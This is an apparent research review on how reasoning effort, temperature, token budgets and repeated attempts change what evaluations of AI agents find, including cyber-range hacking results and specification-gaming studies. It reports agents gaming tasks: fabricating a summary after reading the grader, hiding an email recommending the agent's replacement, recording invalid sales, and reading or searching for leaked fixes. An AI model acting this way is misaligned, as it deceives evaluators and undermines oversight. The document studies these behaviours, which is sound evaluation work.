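# How reasoning effort, temperature and repeated attempts change what tests of AI agents find

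## The settings behind a test result

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to act over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Developers, government institutes and academic groups test agents for danger, for example by checking whether an agent can break into a computer network or whether it deletes files that nobody asked it to delete. The result depends on the model and on a few settings that the testers chose or left at their defaults: how much the model reasons, how many tokens it may use, how randomly it picks them, how many attempts it gets and which attempt counts.

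A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, one token is added to the text, and the computation starts again. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop to act in. In this loop, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the model evaluates the prompt, calls a tool, receives the result and repeats. Each request to the model is a call, and a run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, which many papers call a trajectory. The same model can behave quite differently in a different scaffold, which is why Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, define an agent as a pair of model and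 scaffold.

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker or otherwise try to make a system fail. Strictly, a red-team result shows only how often one model did something in a set of runs, in one scaffold and under one set of settings. Readers usually want a broader conclusion, such as that the model can do it, cannot do it, or seldom does. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a tight token limit that halts an agent in the middle of a cyberattack. The limit makes the test invalid as a measure of the agent's general capacity for cyberattacks. The test is still a valid measure of that model in that scaffold under that limit, but the result may not apply to anything else.

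### How a single run goes

Reasoning effort and temperature change how a single run is likely to go. The scaffold stops a run when it reaches the token budget. Retries and best-of-n change how many runs there are and which one counts as the result.

Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons at each call. Developers offer it as a label or as a number of tokens. OpenAI documents seven labels, from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some of them. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five, from "low" to "max". The model receives the label with the prompt and has learned in training how to behave at each level, as Hallie explains. A label therefore does not set a fixed amount of reasoning. Anthropic calls effort a behavioral signal and not a strict token budget, and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes its levels as relative guidelines. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude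 Fable 5.2* warns that the amount of thinking at a given level can also differ between models. OpenAI also sells a "pro" mode, independent of effort, that uses more model work to produce a single answer.

Reasoning effort changes what an agent does as well as how long it deliberates. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), the average run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol grew from 14.7 calls at low effort to 28.4 at "xhigh" on coding tasks it solved at every effort level. The smaller GPT-5.6-luna made more calls with reasoning off than at low effort, averaging 21.5 and 5.4 respectively on the tasks it solved at every level. It apparently took extra steps to make up for the lack of reasoning.

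Temperature sets how randomly the software picks the next token from the model's probabilities. If token *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* it has

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If a model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, those become about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, but runs still differ in practice because rounding and the way servers batch requests introduce small variations. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent ten times on the same 500 coding tasks at temperature 0, and its score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The effect of changing the temperature varied by model. Their DeepSWE-preview agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at 0, while Devstral-2 scored about the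 same at 0.2 and 0. Testers cannot set the temperature of some models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used temperature 0 for every model except GPT-5.2, which does not support the parameter.

### Where a run stops

The token budget is the cap on all the tokens a run may use, including input, reasoning and output. Reasoning effort also affects how much computing a model gets, but it applies to each call, while the budget covers the whole run. An agent at low effort can still use millions of tokens if it takes many small steps, and maximum effort can use up a small budget in a few calls.

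A design from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, separates the two. In the main experiment of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models at high reasoning effort, with a fixed allowance of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. They capped each run at a total of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the test. Even the smallest cap is more than 300 times the reasoning allowance for one call. For every run they recorded the token count at which the agent first reached its best score, so they could work out from one set of long runs what the result would have been at any smaller budget. A run that first succeeded at 3 million tokens counts as a failure at 2 million and a success at 4 million. The method assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under the smaller cap.

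That assumption can fail, because some budgets are visible to the model. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that shows the model how many tokens remain, so that it can pace itself and finish in time. This budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it. Such a budget affects how the model works during the run as well as when it stops. A separate hard limit caps the output of each call, and OpenAI warns that a call can reach such a limit while the model is still reasoning, before any visible answer appears.

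Testers also count tokens in different ways. The scaffold resends the whole conversation with each call, so the input keeps growing. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent makes three calls, and the countdown of its remaining budget falls by 19,000 tokens because it counts each piece of text only once. Counting everything sent and generated across the same three calls gives almost 36,000. Readers therefore can't tell exactly how long an agent could work from a budget of "100,000 tokens" unless they know which count the report uses.

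A run may end before it reaches a cap because the agent decides, sometimes wrongly, that it has finished. Anthropic notes that Claude Fable 5.2 stops before the work is done more often at low and medium effort. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of agents that operate a web browser, set its cap at 250 steps per run, which was so high that no run reached it.

### How many runs, and which one counts

An attempt is one of several tries at the same goal by an agent or an attacker, and a retry is an attempt made after a failure. An attempt is often a whole run, but one run can also contain many attempts. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, let an agent submit up to 999 answers in a single run. The success rate at *n*, written pass@*n* for tasks and ASR@*n* for attacks, is the share of tasks or attacks that succeed at least once in *n* attempts. It cannot fall as *n* grows, and it can rise a lot. Bjarnason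 and colleagues measured a success rate of 34.4% for one agent with one attempt and 52.9% with five. The agent succeeded in all five attempts on only 15.5% of the tasks, a stricter measure written pass^5.

Best-of-n means making *n* attempts and keeping the one that a selection rule ranks highest. A perfect rule, such as an automatic check that recognizes a working exploit, keeps a success if any attempt succeeds, while a poor rule may keep a failure instead. McFadyen and colleagues took runs without feedback and scored the same runs by the agent's first or last answer instead of its best one. Solve rates fell on most of their tests, but not on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, where agents that reached a correct answer stayed with it.

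Testers can also select results from several versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, its report on the model's tests and safeguards at release, explains that the company tested several snapshots from training, sampled each repeatedly in agent tests, and compiled the scores achieved by any snapshot into its final capability assessment. Anthropic calls this conservative, and it is for dangerous capabilities, where the highest score is the one to worry about. The same rule would be a poor way to estimate how the released model usually behaves.

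### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

An agent's dangerous capabilities are the harmful things it can do when it tries. Its misbehavior rate is the share of runs in which it does something its developer or user did not want, even though nobody asked for harm. The literature usually classes the misbehavior rate under "propensity". *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a model as capable of something if it would usually succeed if it tried, and defines its propensities as its behavioral tendencies. For example, a model may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon but decline to do so. One common form of misbehavior is specification gaming, which means scoring well on a task in a way the task's author did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how often models do this in eight test environments.

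An agent's capability and its tendency to cause harm can vary separately. In the simulated crimes of *VirtualCrime* (2026), two models with similar capability had "over-harm" rates of 18.3% and 5.0%. *PropensityBench* (2025), which gives agents dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, found that general capability was largely unrelated to the tendency to use such tools safely.

Tests of dangerous capability and tests of misbehavior also call for different settings. A tester of dangerous capability wants the settings that bring out the agent's best performance, because an agent that fails under weaker settings might succeed under stronger ones. A misbehavior rate measures how often the agent misbehaves under the tested conditions, so the tester wants the settings people will use, even if these are far from the strongest.

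One setting can move the two in different directions because it affects a run in several ways. More reasoning helps an agent plan and check its work, and may also help it notice that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the pieces of a harmful request over a long text, and the share of safe responses rose from 7% to 60% and then 76% as reasoning effort increased. At low effort, most of the unsafe responses came from models that put the pieces together but didn't recognize the result as harmful.

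But more effort can also mean more actions, or slower ones, and so more chances to cause harm. In *RT-Safe* (2026), where agents must act in real time, raising eight models from default to higher effort barely changed task success, from 94.1% to 94.8%, while collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per run. A plausible reason is that the surroundings keep moving while the model reasons. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found mixed results within one test. High effort significantly raised four of its scores across six models. But in its conflict runs, which the researchers paired by task, the model gave in at high effort but not at the default in 66 pairs, and at the default but not at high effort in 37.

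Higher reasoning effort does not always improve capability. When Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol on 89 terminal tasks, it solved 76 at high effort and 73 at xhigh. Each task ran only once per level, so chance could account for the drop. Repeated attempts have a different effect. They raise the chance that an attack works at least once but do not change the rate of misbehavior per run.

### When a setting is a hidden variable

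Here, a setting is a hidden variable when it changes the result, differs between the test and the use that a reader has in mind, and does not appear in the report. The 250-step cap in CAVEAT would not have been a hidden variable even if the paper had left it out, because no run reached it. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), reasoning effort had a large effect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 32.3% of the general tasks at low effort and 55.9% at high, counting only tasks that it passed in all three attempts. Because of this effect, the paper gives the effort level behind its main results, so the setting is not hidden.

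Testers who leave out a setting may unknowingly accept a default. According to Anthropic, a request that doesn't specify an effort level runs at high on Claude Opus 5 but at medium on Claude Opus 5.5. The scaffold can also set the level. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, documents that the scaffold OpenCode requests medium effort for GPT models, while another, Pi, makes no explicit request. Two teams could therefore report the same model and tasks but have tested at different effort levels.

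An invented example illustrates the definition. Two laboratories test the same model in the same scaffold on the same 100 office tasks, and look for runs in which the agent deletes files nobody asked it to delete. Laboratory A reports 4% and Laboratory B reports 31%.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | medium | high |
| Token budget per run | 200,000 | 2 million |
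| Temperature | provider's default | provider's default |
| Runs per task | 1 | 5 |
| What counts | a deletion in the run | a deletion in any of the 5 runs |
| Reported rate | 4% | 31% |

The gap between the two laboratories' results may have little to do with reasoning effort. Suppose that deletions happen only late in a task, when the agent tidies up, and that 40 of Laboratory A's runs hit the token budget before that point. Its 4 deletions then come from 60 runs, a rate of 6.7%. If every run at Laboratory B reached the tidying stage and had the same chance of a deletion, about 29 tasks in 100 would show at least one deletion in five runs, close to the reported 31. The budget and the counting rule would then explain nearly all of the gap, and effort might explain none of it. To find out whether effort matters, one laboratory would have to repeat its test with only the effort changed.

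Suppose a company uses this agent at medium effort, once per task, with a token budget that no run exhausts. It should expect unwanted deletions in about 7% of its runs, which neither laboratory reported. If Laboratory A left its token budget out of its report, that budget is a hidden variable for the company. The number of runs per task is another if Laboratory B left it out. Temperature is not a hidden variable, because the company also uses the default. If Laboratory A had reported its budget and that 40 runs ended when they reached it, the company could have calculated the 7% itself.

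## Token budgets and measured dangerous capability

A token budget that stops runs early, as Laboratory A's did, can also make an agent look incapable of a cyberattack that it could have completed with more tokens. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from hacking tests, many of them run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Success as a function of tokens

McFadyen and colleagues turn the token counts from their long runs into a curve that gives the success rate at every budget up to the cap. For run *i*, let *s<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the agent ever submits a correct answer and 0 if it does not, and let *κ<sub>i</sub>* be the number of tokens used when the first correct answer arrives. The curve for that run is

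$$S_i(t) = s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where **1** stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and for 0 otherwise. The curve is therefore 0 until the agent succeeds and 1 from then on. The average over *N* runs is the success rate at budget *t*:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S_i(t)$$

Suppose five runs are each capped at 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 1, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the other two reach the cap without succeeding. The success rate is then 20% at a budget of 2 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million.

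This curve cannot fall, because a run that has succeeded keeps its success. If it is still rising at the cap, some of the failed runs would probably have succeeded with more tokens, and the reported score is a lower bound on what the agent could do in that scaffold. If the curve has been flat for a long stretch, more tokens would probably have changed little. To tell the two cases apart, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

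$$g = \frac{S(\text{cap}) - S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The result, *g*, is the growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They count a curve as flat when *g* is below 1. This is a strict standard, since a curve that gains a third of a point when the budget doubles still counts as rising.

### Seven tests at budgets of up to 100 million tokens

The study came out in June 2026 and covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six of them, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, took five tests unrelated to dangerous capabilities: TerminalBench (work on a command line), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many academic fields) and HealthBench (clinical reasoning). Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without.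 To keep long runs going, the scaffold replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. It ended a run early if the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer.

For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused data that AISI had collected in nearly the same way. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, exercises in which an attacker proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network built for practice attacks), with up to 100 million. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to stealing data from a protected database. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the range has about 20 machines and that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

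On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had stalled at a low level, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off with a large part of the attack complete.

Results on the five harmless tests varied much more. The table gives the average gain when the budget rises from what other testers usually allow to the cap in this study. The last column converts each gain to a common scale.

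| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

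The two large gains have wide margins of error, plus or minus 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, and the FrontierMath set had only twelve tasks. TerminalBench shows little gain in the fourth column mainly because other testers already allow many tokens on it, so the study added little to the budget. Its score rose almost as much per tenfold increase in tokens as FrontierMath's did. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench barely changed on either measure.

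Newer models made better use of large token budgets. On the capture-the-flag tasks, ranking models by how steeply their scores rose with tokens gave almost the same order as ranking them by release date (a rank correlation of 0.94). Newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, but they did not save tokens as consistently. A test with a small fixed budget therefore tends to understate how much a new model improves on its predecessors.

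Tillman (2026) offers an explanation in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. Developers cap the computation a reasoning model can use on each training problem. Early reasoning models seem to have gained from extra tokens only up to about that cap. Tillman argues that some recent models keep improving far beyond it, which he calls compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master this only within the past year and perhaps only in some fields. Compute extrapolation should be easier where small steps of progress are easy to recognize, as in mathematics and hacking. The gains on FrontierMath, HealthBench and the hacking tests fit this account, but outsiders can't check it directly because they don't know how much computation developers spent per problem in training.

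### Late successes and what they cost

Three months before McFadyen and colleagues, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described the same problem in hacking tests by AISI and the security company Irregular. AISI allowed agents 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far more than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, all of these tasks would have seemed too hard for the models.

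AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. It gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so the success rate rises by about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern held, the next 5 points would require another 50 million tokens per run.

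One such run is cheap. At the 50-million-token cap, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to almost $100 on a few of the hardest. Repeated runs add up, and at $10 each, five runs at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model. Prices also vary so much between models that a budget in dollars is a poor guide to the budget in tokens. AISI paid roughly $85 for a range run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but put the cost of the same number of tokens at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download.

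To decide how large a budget is worth paying for, Irregular proposes a measure called cost per success:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{total cost of all attempts}}{\text{number of successes}}$$

With a very small budget, nearly every run fails, so the number of tokens used per success is high. It falls as the budget grows and more runs finish. Beyond some point it rises again, because the extra tokens go mostly to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve. Both AISI's and Irregular's data showed this pattern. AISI recommends finding the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success, as a way to measure capability without using too many tokens.

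In tests for dangerous capability, the budget with the lowest cost per success seems too small. Suppose that ten runs at $10 each produce two successes, and ten runs at $40 each produce three. Each success costs $50 at the smaller budget and $133 at the larger one. But a tester who settles on $10 misses a third of the successes seen at $40, and an attacker who expects to gain thousands of dollars from the target has good reason to spend more.

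### Time horizons

Token budgets also affect time horizons, which many forecasts of AI progress rely on. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds with a chosen probability. AISI uses a probability of 80% for its hacking tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. At that budget, the time horizon of the best available models doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, until two models released in the spring of 2026 beat the trend by a wide margin.

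In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared that budget with one of 50 million tokens. The larger budget raised the time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14, and one recent model's from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The trend in time horizons for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If the horizon doubled every four months at the small budget, it would double every two and a half months at the larger one.

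A fixed budget distorts time horizons because long tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The tokens needed grew with human working time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long takes five to ten times as many tokens. A tight budget therefore makes the longest tasks impossible first, whatever the agent's skill. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, which is twelve times the cap used for the 4.7-month figure.

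AISI acknowledged that its small cap understates what models can do. It kept the cap because a constant budget makes models from different years comparable, and because without it the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt without it. The shortage of long tasks also makes the 14-hour estimate rough. In May the longest task took a human expert 12 hours and only six took 8 hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the tasks it was fitted to. The evidence that a larger budget greatly lengthens the horizon is much stronger than the evidence for the exact number of hours.

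### One long run or several short ones

The same number of tokens can be used for one long run or several short ones. A long run lets the agent build on what it has learned and repair its mistakes, while several short runs give it fresh starts, which help when an early mistake would otherwise ruin the whole attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by splitting a total budget *B* equally among *k* runs and checking whether at least one succeeded. The table shows the results on the five harmless tests when *B* equals the cap, and the total budget at which ten short runs begin to do better than one long run.

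| Test | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs pull ahead from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the agent only answers questions, and a new attempt takes few tokens. In the other three tests, the agent works step by step in a computer environment, and splitting the token budget across several attempts helps only if each attempt has enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the short runs do, because it assumes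 a perfect rule for choosing among the ten.

McFadyen and colleagues did not make this comparison for hacking, but it can be made for The Last Ones, which takes at least 30 million tokens to complete. If a tester split 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million, no model would complete the attack. A strong model would have a good chance in a single run of 100 million, since a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests. Two testers could therefore both truthfully report using 100 million tokens and reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model can take over the network.

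### Feedback on answers

Extra tokens also help more when the agent knows whether it has succeeded. In the main experiment's feedback condition, the agent learned after each submission whether its answer was correct (on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and a fully correct answer ended the run. Without feedback, the agent saw only a message that its answer had been saved. Further submissions still raised success on all five tests without feedback, because a run counted as solved if any of its answers was right.

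Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent has no tools for checking an answer. Submissions after the first added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no significant difference to final success on the other three tests, but on TerminalBench agents made 90% of their gains within 5 submissions with it, compared with 14 without.

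On Humanity's Last Exam, agents needed 12 or 13 submissions, mostly short guesses, to achieve 90% of the gain. A score reached that way is a poor guide to how an agent would do in an attack that allows only one try, for example because a wrong password locks the account. But hacking often provides its own feedback, since an exploit either opens the machine or doesn't. AISI thinks extra tokens help so much in hacking because the agent can test an exploit, see it fail and try another.

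In all the study's hacking runs, however, the agent learned whether it had completed the task, but it got no hints about partial progress. There were no matching runs where the agent had to judge for itself whether it had succeeded, so nobody can say how much of the steady improvement up to 50 million tokens depended on this feedback.

### The Zero Energy range

By the end of 2026, The Last Ones, which simulates a small and weakly defended network, had become too easy for the strongest models. AISI then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

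Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and its chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

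A shorter time limit could have reversed the finding. With a limit of five hours per run, GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed all 12 times, assuming it worked at the same pace. A limit of 24 hours would have turned more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra also cost almost three times as much as the most expensive run in AISI's March experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because a success rate of zero is consistent both with being far from a solution and with needing more time. Plotting its progress against tokens would help distinguish the two.

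In these runs, the model had advantages that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. But the cost of such runs is likely to fall. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023. If the cost of hacking fell at the same rate, a run that costs $168 today would cost about $13 in a year.

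### How far a low score is only a lower bound

Testers who see curves like these often conclude that a low score is only a lower bound. This is true here in a narrow sense, because McFadyen and colleagues credit each run with its best answer, so a larger budget cannot reduce the score. On HealthBench, however, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so scores might well fall with more tokens if the test counted the last answer instead.

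The claim is also uninformative when more tokens no longer improve a model's results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones well before the token budget became the limit, so its low score there reflects something about the model. In runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from this whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. In either case, more tokens in the same scaffold would probably not have got it much further.

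Some plateaus come from the test itself. Nearly every HealthBench run ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and hardly any came near the cap of 10 million tokens. The flat curve therefore shows that these agents in this scaffold ran out of new answers early. McFadyen and colleagues leave open the possibility that a scaffold that pushed the agents to find different answers might have produced a different curve. To distinguish weak models from tests that restrict them too much, AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing.

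The main evidence against steady gains at high token budgets comes from software engineering. METR (2026) describes a common practice of reporting the score at which performance levels off as the budget grows, and quotes METR's own time-horizon research, which gave models enough tokens to reach such a plateau. AISI acknowledged in March that METR's results suggest the steady gains may not hold for all software tasks. The near-zero gain on SWE-Bench Pro also suggests this. So a low score on a software test with a large budget may be close to the best the agent can do in that scaffold. Very long tasks are probably the exceptions. On MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and got further than any earlier one, on work that would take a human engineer weeks.

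METR also points out that a score at the plateau has no clear meaning if scores never plateau, as happened on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. One alternative is to fix a target score and report the least spending that reaches it. This number seems more useful for a dangerous capability because it measures what an attack costs. But if the agent never solves a task, testers can only report how much they spent without success.

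An attacker using the agent outside the test might achieve less than its score suggests, even where the score is a sound lower bound on what the agent can do in the test. The Last Ones has no defenders and begins after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly reports that its tasks are tidier than real work, and that performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

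Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that AI agents may be improving more slowly at evading detection than at breaking in. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for evading detection was 52%, up from 51%. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A larger token budget gives an agent more chances to find a way in, though on a monitored network it may also give defenders more chances to detect the agent.

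## Reasoning effort and unprompted misbehavior

A larger token budget mostly raises measured capability, because it gives an agent more chances to succeed. Higher reasoning effort could raise or lower the rate of misbehavior, even without hostile instructions. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner set out two rival hypotheses. If a model games tasks on impulse but tends to reason in well-behaved ways, more reasoning should reduce gaming by letting the model reconsider. If gaming results from the reasoning itself, because the model figures out how the scoring works and decides to exploit it, more reasoning should increase gaming.

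One run from their tests looks like deliberate gaming. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty. The agent opened the script that would grade its work, saw that it checked only the format of the summaries, and made up a summary of the missing article. A model that did no reasoning might also have made one up because the task called for it. The result would look the same to a grader, but more reasoning might prevent impulsive fabrication and encourage deliberate fabrication.

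### Eight chances to game a task

Each of the suite's eight environments offers a different way to game the task.

| Environment | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the link for rating the agent more often from rude customers than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the agent more often than one about a different product |
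| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy problems | Submitting code that passes every test, including one that is wrong |
| Coding, hard problems | The same, on harder problems |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Picking a wrong answer because the prompt says that it will score highly |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a harmful action because it brings a high reward |

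Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high meant 16,000. The other three models used their developers' "low" and "high" settings. Averaged over the environments, all six models gamed more at high effort. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's models, and the error bars for low and high effort overlapped in three of the six.

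If effort made no difference and the six models' results were independent, all six would trend upward by chance only once in 64 tries. But the results are not independent, because every model took the same eight tests. The error bars also reflect only random variation between runs. In the sales environment, for example, each result comes from 100 runs of the same prompt, so the bars don't measure how much the result would change with a different sales task.

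The differences between environments suggest that the measured effect of reasoning effort depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. Every model gamed at least one environment less at high effort. In the sales environment, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 recorded more. If the suite had included several more tasks like the sales one, the overall result might have been that Claude models behave better at higher effort.

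The two Claude models gamed the most, or tied for the most, with reasoning turned off. Their gaming fell when they reasoned a little and rose again when they reasoned a lot. Both hypotheses could be right about these models: a little reasoning may stop some impulsive gaming, while much more reasoning may turn up new exploits. A tester who compared only "none" with "high" would have missed this pattern and might have concluded that reasoning hardly matters.

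These models are now old, and the Claude models gamed the least of all those tested. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that METR found a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to game an early version of MirrorCode in about 80% of its attempts. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but we can't use the low rates from 2025 to predict how much a current Claude model games, or how effort affects it.

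### Training to reason is a different cause

In the same paper, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report a much larger effect from reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. They compared four open models from before this training with their successors from after it. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms, so a rate of 10% would become between 13.2% and 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding environments and 43% in the others.

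Training changes the model itself, while the effort setting changes how much a finished model reasons, so this is not evidence about the setting. All four trained models had practiced on math and coding problems with automatic checks, and some may have been rewarded for gaming those checks. If so, they would have learned to game checks and might do it at any effort level. The general style of reasoning could also be the cause. The researchers could not tell the two explanations apart in the leading commercial models because they could not see those models' training runs.

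The smallest increase, 32%, came from a pair of OLMo models in which the earlier model had already learned to imitate written reasoning. In the other three pairs, the earlier model was not a reasoning model, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training with the effect of reasoning before acting. Users worried about gaming can control only the second, by lowering the reasoning effort. The OLMo pair comes closest to isolating the effect of the training, although its later model was also trained on preferences between answers.

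### Looking up the answer

Sun and colleagues report the largest effect of the reasoning effort setting itself. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real software projects, and the original test machines contained each project's history, which sometimes included the fix the agent was supposed to write. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

The researchers then deleted the history and blocked most of the internet. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, though the attempts failed. Its solve rate at xhigh dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%. Copying probably explains part of the apparent improvement in programming at high effort, and a tester who keeps the best of several attempts may keep a copied one. The researchers ran each task only once per effort level, but chance is very unlikely to explain gaps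 this large.

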